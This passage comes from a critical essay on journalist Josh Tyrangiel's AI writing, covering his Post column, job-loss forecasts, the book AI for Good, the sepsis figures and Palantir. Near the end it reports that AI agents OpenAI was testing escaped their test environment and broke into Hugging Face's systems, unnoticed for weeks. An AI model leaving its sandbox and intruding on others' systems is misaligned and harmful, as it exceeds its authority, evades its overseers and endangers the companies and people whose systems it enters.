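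Tyrangiel wanted veterans and the person at the other end to be able to see all of a veteran's care at once, a "god view". Under his plan, a language model would ask veterans how they were feeling and pass them to a person as soon as it detected distress. Isaacson asked whether psychological problems were exactly where people wanted human empathy. Tyrangiel said that the model should not become the counsellor, but should free people "to actually solve human problems".

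In the essay he admitted that there was a risk, as quoted in *WaPo: Use AI To 'Warp Speed' Entire Govt.*, a hostile article on the right-wing site The National Pulse. "Is the risk worse than an average of 18 veterans killing themselves each day?" he asked. "I don't think so." This comparison would only work if the system prevented all of those deaths. The proposal should be judged by whether fewer veterans would die with automated check-ins than without them. That depends on how often the model would miss someone in danger and how many veterans would answer it honestly, or at all.

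As evidence that the goal was achievable, he cited the country's success in making and distributing vaccines in six months. But delivering a vaccine is largely a logistics problem, and better records can solve only the logistical part of suicide prevention. He was more persuasive when he recommended the software industry's method of starting with one small use and learning from it. That advice fits poorly with a one-year national target, although he thought Americans needed a very big goal before they would see the value of the technology.

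### Why government buys software badly

Tyrangiel's account of procurement is the strongest part of his case. He owed much of it to Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of the non-profit Code for America. Software is never finished, because its makers keep changing it as they learn what users need, but a civil servant has to get approval for a product with a definite cost and end date. Government adds rules for such purchases and hardly ever removes any, because removing them is dull and difficult.

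Officials are then judged on how well they enforce the rules, however absurd. They can follow the rules and get bad software, or take a chance and possibly have to explain themselves to Congress. Each round drives more of the capable people out of government, which makes the next purchase worse. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had told Tyrangiel that government was the perfect enemy of software.

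This explanation is also a reason to doubt the essay's larger ambition, since AI is software that the same officials would have to buy under the same rules. Tyrangiel accepted that government would need to tolerate some risk, but saw little willingness to do so in either party. He said Democrats treated the number of federal jobs as a "sacred cow", while many Republicans wanted to prove government illegitimate and had no interest in improving it. He praised President Biden for delegating AI policy to capable people, especially the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but wrote that "the vision remains so small compared with the possibilities."

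Less than a year later, a new administration tried to bring AI into government quickly, though not in the way Tyrangiel had proposed. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for President Trump, reportedly ran sensitive government data through AI programs to look for spending to cut. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, warned that this could lead to machines replacing civil servants. They were not responding to Tyrangiel, who had written about improving services, but his "god view" would also require agencies to combine a great deal of personal information, which an official could use for purposes he never intended.

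DOGE's record also suggests that Tyrangiel misjudged one obstacle, the fear of losing federal jobs, which he had described as a matter of Democratic politics. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argued that tying AI to staff cuts had made it harder for agencies to adopt the technology, because doing so damaged trust and did little to change how agencies worked. It recommended presenting AI as a way to improve services and rewarding responsible risk-taking, which is close to what Tyrangiel had wanted.

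Agencies have found uses for AI since then. The government's own inventory listed 3,611 by April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). That total shows how widely AI has spread through the executive branch, but it doesn't measure whether people get food stamps or medical care more reliably.

### Regulation and jobs in March 2024

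Tyrangiel told Isaacson that he was not afraid of some regulation and could not see why the United States had not taken the first steps. He described two ideas he had heard from others. One was to regulate the data companies use to train AI, so that systems would not discriminate or rely on stolen work. The other was to track the advanced chips that each company or person holds, much as governments track uranium and plutonium. Anyone planning serious harm with AI would need enormous computing power, and chips are physical objects that can be counted.

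He did not commit to either. He wanted at least a privacy law and some action on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and he hoped for "something basic" by the end of 2024. Isaacson suggested that the lack of regulation might be the reason America led the world in AI. Tyrangiel doubted that it led by as much as people assumed, since China was doing very well and Abu Dhabi had a competitive state-run language model. He did not want to put "a handbrake on A.I. development". He noticed that some people in the industry were publicly asking for regulation, while others said in private that they should move as fast as possible until it came.

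On jobs, Tyrangiel relied on economists, most of whom had told him to expect no dramatic change for three to five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not show a large reduction in jobs even for translators and transcribers, whose work seemed the most exposed, but its outlook for five to ten years ahead was much worse. The optimistic economists said that new technologies had always created new kinds of work, and Tyrangiel found that the effects of past changes, such as industrialisation and the tractor, had levelled out.

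Tyrangiel did not claim to know whether AI would follow the pattern, and he did not think long-run averages settled the matter for the people affected. Eliminating drudgery, he said, "sounds great unless you put food on your table through the act of drudgery." He also expected AI to affect people's pay within six months to five years. That is hard to reconcile with several years of calm unless he meant that pay would change before the number of jobs did. He later returned to the subject at The Atlantic.

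### The Oprah Winfrey programme

In September 2024 the American network ABC broadcast *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special*, the Backstory Partners programme that Aboard's notes call a collaboration between Tyrangiel and Winfrey. Jaime Eliezer Karas directed it, so Tyrangiel was a producer. Disney+'s *AI and the Future of Us* (2024) lists the programme at 45 minutes and gives its aim as "demystifying the technology" and helping viewers navigate a fast-changing future. The column had much the same aim, but the programme was for an audience that might never read a newspaper's opinion pages.

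The guests included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two prominent critics of the technology industry. They used the programme to introduce viewers to what they call the AI dilemma, according to *BONUS*, an episode of their podcast Your Undivided Attention. The episode describes the world's present course on AI as leading to an "anti-human future". Tyrangiel had told Isaacson six months earlier that AI had some of the worst public relations imaginable for a technology, yet his programme gave time to two of the people most worried about it. That was consistent with his view at Vice that journalists should try to understand people's reasons.

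Others thought such programmes encouraged too much worry. In *Oprah Joins the AI Conversation*, a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute, Jennifer Huddleston discussed Winfrey's entry into the debate as part of a natural tendency to play down the benefits of AI and stress the risks. Tyrangiel's March essay can be criticised for doing the opposite, so his work that year was not consistently optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

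### Leaving the Post

On 26 February 2025 Bezos told the Post's staff that its opinion section would write every day in support of "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views for others to publish. He offered Shipley the chance to lead the new section, but only if his answer was "hell yes". Shipley had wanted a "broader, pluralistic place" and resigned, according to Michigan Public's *Jeff Bezos' revamp of 'Washington Post' opinions leads editor to quit*, an NPR report.

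In October 2024 Bezos stopped the Post's opinion section from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and more than 300,000 people cancelled their digital subscriptions within days. Several editorial writers resigned over the decision, and journalists from the news and opinion sides left for other publications, including The Atlantic.

Shipley, the editor who created Tyrangiel's column, had now left. Tyrangiel had argued for competition and private enterprise, but also for a more capable government and some regulation, so it is hard to say how well his views would have suited the new policy. On 2 May 2025, about nine weeks after Shipley's resignation, The Atlantic announced that it had hired Tyrangiel as a staff writer. The order of events does not establish why he left the Post.

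## The Atlantic and the book AI for Good, 2025 to 2026

Tyrangiel's biggest article for The Atlantic, *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs*, took him at least five months. It was published on 10 February (MIT, 2026) and was the cover story of the March 2026 issue. The economists he interviewed included two who work at MIT. In March 2024 he had said that most economists expected no dramatic change for three to five years, but two years later he found them divided.

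### How fast the jobs might go

Economists on both sides thought speed mattered most. If 3 percent of the people in an occupation retire or lose their jobs each year, hardly anyone notices, even though more than a quarter of the jobs are gone after a decade. Lift operators disappeared this way. David Autor of MIT contrasted such slow declines with what happened after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Within six years the United States had lost about 2 million manufacturing jobs, 13 percent of the total, and many workers in the worst-hit places have still not recovered.

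Autor's colleague Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, expected AI to spread slowly. Companies have to connect it to their own data and to old computers that few people understand, and their staff will argue about how to do it. Electricity took about 40 years to produce its main economic gains for a similar reason. Factories had steam engines in the basement that drove machines through shafts and belts. Owners had to rebuild the whole factory to use electric motors, and most waited until the old equipment wore out.

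Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thought his colleagues understood the data but not the technology. Earlier machines were dumb, so people had to install them and learn to trust them. Smart machines can do part of that work themselves, and Tyrangiel reported that AI tools for installing other AI tools were already cutting installation time by as much as half. Competition would then speed up adoption, because once one consulting firm uses AI to sell the same report for less, its rivals must follow. Korinek expected noticeable job losses in 2026. Tyrangiel disclosed that Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, a leading AI company.

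On television, Tyrangiel turned this into a dispute between generations. In Bennett and Jacobson's *How worried should Americans be as AI threatens jobs*, a PBS NewsHour interview in April, he described "a cohort of much younger economists" who thought older economists were wrong about the technology. In May he told Walter Isaacson that these younger economists believed the change might take three to five years, and that unemployment could rise to 10 or 15 percent. But the article names only one economist on that side, Korinek, and does not divide economists by age. Tyrangiel may well have spoken to others, but his readers could not tell how many or how they had arrived at three to five years.

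### Why chief executives might cut jobs anyway

The heads of Walmart, Amazon, Ford and other large companies declined or ignored Tyrangiel's requests for interviews, so he relied on two people they talk to. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, said that investors had run out of patience with promises about AI and expected results in 2026, and that the quickest way to produce them was to cut staff. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, had questioned executives at a conference in Idaho, and several told her they felt trapped. They said Wall Street would oust them if they did not replace workers with AI, but that the damage to the country would be enormous if every company did so at once.

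This is the most useful argument in the article because it doesn't depend on Korinek being right. A company can cut jobs to please investors before its software can do the work, and its competitors may feel obliged to do the same.

Tyrangiel later made the evidence sound more direct. He told the NewsHour that the chief executives "all said to me" that cuts would follow if they had no gains to show, and that most did not want to speak on the record. He may have had private conversations that he couldn't use in the article, or may have been condensing what Hoffman and Raimondo told him. Neither is disinterested, since Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board and Raimondo, a possible presidential candidate, co-founded a venture capital firm.

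He also said the executives privately wanted Washington to regulate AI and plan for job losses. He found little interest there. A programme already paid for retraining and relocation for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Senator Gary Peters had tried in 2018 to extend it to those who lost their jobs to automation, but his bill died, and Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in 2022. The strongest demands came from the left and the populist right. Bernie Sanders wanted a shorter working week and a tax on robots, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, wanted the government to own perhaps half of the AI companies.

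Tyrangiel's own recommendation was much smaller: that the Bureau of Labor Statistics enlarge its monthly survey of 60,000 households and add questions about AI at work, at a cost of a few million dollars. This would help settle the argument between the economists, but it wouldn't help anyone who had already lost a job.

### Isaacson's objection

The figures available to Tyrangiel were inconclusive. Researchers at Stanford had found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen about 13 percent since late 2022. Other economists answered that youth employment rises and falls with the economy and that interest rates had jumped in the same period. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, told him it was too early to see an effect. If companies were quietly keeping workers they no longer needed, productivity should have been weak, but it was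 growing strongly.

In *AI for Good? The Case Against AI Doomerism*, broadcast on PBS on 19 May 2026, Isaacson said he had been hearing such predictions of job losses for three to five years, yet the latest figures showed more people in work. Tyrangiel agreed that the losses had not appeared in the data, but said the economists who were worried thought job losses were inevitable and expected significant change by the end of the year.

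In that reply, Tyrangiel concedes Isaacson's point about the present. He at least sets a date by which the forecast could fail, but he doesn't explain why anyone should believe it when earlier forecasts were wrong. Korinek's argument about self-installing software offers a reason, and Tyrangiel had mentioned that argument to Isaacson a minute earlier. In the article, he had also accepted that a change this fast might not show up in the statistics until it was too late to prepare.

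He was more reassuring in *Everything You've Heard About AI Is Missing the Point*, his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. He wrote, "Your job isn't going away, but it's likely to change", although he added that nobody knew exactly what would happen. Readers of the cover story would have had trouble believing that their jobs weren't going away.

### The argument of AI for Good

Simon & Schuster published *AI for Good*, which grew out of the Post column, on 12 May 2026. Tyrangiel had explained its main idea to Derek Thompson (2026) in February, on a Plain English podcast episode about the cover story. He thought many people dismissed AI because they distrusted the companies selling it, which he found logical after 15 years of social media. But he thought they would respond differently if they could "imagine the tech without the tech companies". He called the technology amazing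 and thought it would very likely be misused.

The book follows doctors, teachers and officials who use AI in their work. Tyrangiel told Vital City, a New York policy publication, that none of the projects he studied worked without humans in the loop. He also thought that refusing to take part would leave the choices to the companies, as it had with social media. He argued at a talk in June that society must not reject AI out of fear, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From “AI for Good”* (2026).

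It is reasonable to judge a tool by what people do with it, but it is harder to separate the tool from its maker, as the book's own examples show. The tutoring program Tyrangiel describes runs on OpenAI's model, and Palantir built the vaccine dashboard that first impressed him. A school or hospital that depends on such a company also depends on its prices, priorities and handling of data.

### Sepsis at the Cleveland Clinic

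Tyrangiel's favourite example is software that warns doctors about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that he says kills about 350,000 Americans a year. Its early signs resemble those of a cold or dehydration, and treatment works best when it starts quickly. The software reads a patient's test results, vital signs and notes, estimates the risk and alerts the staff, who decide what to do.

He told Isaacson that the Cleveland Clinic had used this software to cut sepsis deaths by 41 percent "over the course of a year," saving a thousand lives. He also said that the clinic had made its staff more aware of sepsis, and that the software deserved only part of the credit. He gave the same period and percentage to the Seattle station KIRO 7.

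The period is wrong. Barrett (2026), in *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book for Lawfare, gives the decline as 40 percent from 2021 to 2024. Slides on the clinic's hospital care, published by the National Academies, give the yearly ratio of patients who died to the number expected to die given how ill they were: 1.16 in 2021, 0.95 in 2022, 0.75 in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024. The ratio fell by about 40 percent over the three years, and the largest fall in any one year was about 21 percent.

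The timing also weakens the case for crediting the software. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that two of its hospitals had tested the program, made by Bayesian Health. One of them, Fairview, used it on more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025, by which time most of the decline had happened. The slides mention an AI alert, so an earlier tool may have helped, but the clinic was also changing how its staff treated sepsis. Becker’s Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic implements ‘code sepsis’ protocol to rapidly assess, treat patients* describes teams that go to the bedside when a nurse suspects sepsis. A doctor there credited the clinic's efforts, including these teams, with saving about 500 additional lives in a year.

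The figure of a thousand lives probably comes from a different year. Cleveland Clinic's *State of the Clinic 2025* (2025) reports 992 lives saved in 2025 through "enhanced sepsis management", which includes the teams and training as well as the software. Tyrangiel seems to have combined a three-year percentage with a one-year count and credited both to the AI pilot.

Tyrangiel is more careful in his book than in his interviews. According to Barrett, the book reports that the clinic's leaders did not give AI all the credit, and that doctors may have been more alert because they knew the software was checking their work. It also says the system raised too many false alarms, which took up nurses' and doctors' time. The clinic announced a tenfold reduction in false alerts at Fairview, but this was relative to older tools, so there could still be many. In earlier research by Bayesian Health, doctors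 confirmed about one case in three.

That research, at five hospitals, gives a better idea of what the software might achieve. Bayesian Health reported an 18 percent relative reduction in deaths, less than half of what Tyrangiel claimed on television. The company and the Cleveland Clinic, which has invested in it, both have an interest in the result. Even so, a reduction of that size would be a large benefit for a disease this common, and it would support Tyrangiel's conclusion in the book that AI can be useful without being perfect.

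### Khanmigo

The education chapters follow Khanmigo, a tutoring program that the non-profit Khan Academy built with OpenAI. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, had become famous for free video lessons. OpenAI approached him before it released ChatGPT, and his staff found that its model was unreliable at elementary mathematics and invented both facts and sources to support them. The model was also designed as an assistant that gives answers, whereas a tutor has to withhold them and ask questions. Khan's staff adapted the model, but some of their changes produced new hallucinations.

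Barrett reports that 53 school districts with 65,000 students tried the tutor. Students in Newark were unimpressed, and one told Tyrangiel it was not close to being an actual teacher. A superintendent in Indiana saw promise but said many of her students did not know how to ask questions, which is a serious problem for a tutor that depends on their questions. Khan said self-motivated students were benefiting, while others didn't engage or only tried to get answers from it.

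Teachers got more from Khanmigo. In Indiana, Tyrangiel watched a chemistry teacher who had grown tired of lecturing to blank faces. She gave the program her lesson plan and a list of the materials in her classroom, and used it to turn the lecture into a lab. The pupils worked together and called her over when they were ready for her to test them. Tyrangiel told Vital City that some teachers were using the program to make changes that would normally take years of trial and error.

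The evidence for this comes from a reporter's visits to a few classrooms. He saw a joyful lesson but did not show that the pupils learned more chemistry. In the book he also noted that more districts were using Khanmigo, and wrote that the marketplace had given its verdict. But the districts were buying it for pupils, who had given a different verdict. His summary for the Next Big Idea Club introduced this mixed story by claiming that an algorithm might be "the best teacher you never had".

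### The reviews

Max Chafkin reviewed the book for The New York Times in May and found it breezy, concise and well observed. He also thought that it was the kind of book management consultants recommend, and that its closing appeal to use technology for social good was so predictable that AI could have written it. He compared it to a travelogue whose author does not always return with a deep understanding of what he saw.

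Barrett was warmer. He liked the reporting, compared Tyrangiel's approach to Michael Lewis's and called the book an engaging antidote to alarmist coverage. He disclosed that Tyrangiel had been his boss for five years at Bloomberg Businessweek, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight. But he also questioned whether the pupils who did well with Khanmigo would have done just as well without it, and whether smaller classes and better-paid teachers would help more. He thought a model built specifically to teach algebra might work better than an adapted ChatGPT, a possibility the book does not consider.

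Both men admired the chapter on Kristy Johnson, an MIT researcher whose son does not speak. She collected recordings of children like him, along with their parents' judgements of what each sound meant, and used them to train AI to interpret the sounds. A reviewer for Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, found her dedication moving but quoted Tyrangiel's admission that a translation device was still "a ways off". The reviewer called the book well-intentioned but doubted that it would excite most readers about AI.

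### Palantir

The sharpest disagreement was over Palantir, a company that combines and organises data for businesses, armies and government agencies. Peter Thiel, an investor and prominent Trump supporter, co-founded it. The book opens with the YouTube video that Tyrangiel credits with awakening his interest in AI, in which General Perna, a Palantir customer, praises the company's product. The publisher's description, reproduced in News Items, does not mention Palantir, but Chafkin points out in a review that the video came from a Palantir conference.

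Chafkin, who has written a biography of Thiel, thought Palantir seemed out of place among the book's teachers and medical workers, since its software also supported the Trump administration's violent immigration raids. Barrett made the same objection and added that critics accused Palantir of enabling excessive government surveillance. He wrote that many people would not consider such a company an example of "AI for good", and called it a misstep for Tyrangiel to dismiss that discussion as "kind of trivial".

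Tyrangiel had given his defence to Isaacson in May, before Barrett's review appeared. He said the left hated Palantir because of Thiel, while the right disliked it for challenging the established military contractors. He pointed out that Palantir's other well-known co-founder, Alex Karp, called himself a socialist and had supported Kamala Harris. He said the company cultivated a mystique, but its work was "almost comically dull". By his account, it cleaned up data and put it on dashboards so people running an organisation could see what they were dealing with.

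Tyrangiel had a good example from the Cleveland Clinic, where Palantir's software helped administrators predict when patients would arrive and leave. He said it had cut emergency room waits by 90 minutes. A cut that large matters a great deal to a person waiting in pain, but Isaacson was underwhelmed and said a Hilton hotel could install something similar.

None of this answers the critics, who object to what some of Palantir's customers do with the software. Dull work can still do harm, because an agency can use combined records to find people to deport as well as vaccine supplies. Karp's politics have no bearing on that, and Palantir chooses its customers. In his summary of the book, Tyrangiel complained that DOGE had used AI to dismantle government services and wrote that tools "reflect the intentions of whoever’s holding them", but he did not apply that test to Palantir's immigration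 work.

He came closer when Isaacson raised facial recognition on street cameras in New Orleans. Tyrangiel said people were right to object if nobody had consulted them or explained how they might benefit. He thought the best uses of AI required trust in institutions, but admitted that the argument was circular, because people had no reason to trust an institution that used AI against them. That was a much better answer than "kind of trivial", though he didn't say how to resolve the circularity.

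### "Very worried"

In September 2026 Tyrangiel discussed AI with Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor-in-chief, on PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic full episode, 9/4/26* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. When Goldberg asked how worried people should be about AI going rogue, Tyrangiel said, "We should be very worried."

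He said, figuratively, that the world had now seen AI commit a felony, and he blamed OpenAI for faulty instructions and supervision. He was most troubled that, by his account, the company had not noticed for weeks. If agents could get into two well-defended technology companies, he asked, what would happen to power grids, hospitals and the international banking system?

In his book summary he had called hype the enemy, and in May he had complained that predictions of doom made people stop listening. Now he compared the agents' messages to *Saving Private Ryan*, though this time he was responding to something that had happened. He still defended the book, telling Goldberg that AI, used properly, could make nearly every system that runs on data 25 to 50 percent better. He gave no source for that range.

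Tyrangiel thought data centres attracted so much anger because software gives people nothing physical to be angry at. He also thought President Trump was out of touch in promising communities money from the centres. But he did not want to block them all, because getting the best out of AI would take more computing power.

He was firmer on regulation than he had been at the Post. In March 2024 he had relayed the idea of tracking advanced chips like uranium without endorsing it. Speaking to Goldstein in *How AI Could Actually Make the World Better*, a podcast about the book, he recommended the regulation of nuclear weapons as a model for AI and called for urgent international rules that included China. His precedent was President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed international oversight of a dangerous technology that few people understood and several countries possessed.

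The comparison is weaker in some respects than Tyrangiel acknowledged. Governments controlled the bombs that worried Eisenhower, while private companies make the most powerful AI, and models, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Tyrangiel also said that only a few hundred people really understood these systems and that all of them worked at the leading AI companies, so it is unclear who would do the inspecting. He did not say what the rules should require, or how the United States could agree on them with China while competing with it for computing power. Goldberg ended by saying he was not hopeful that Washington could manage such sophisticated governance, and Tyrangiel said he tended to agree.
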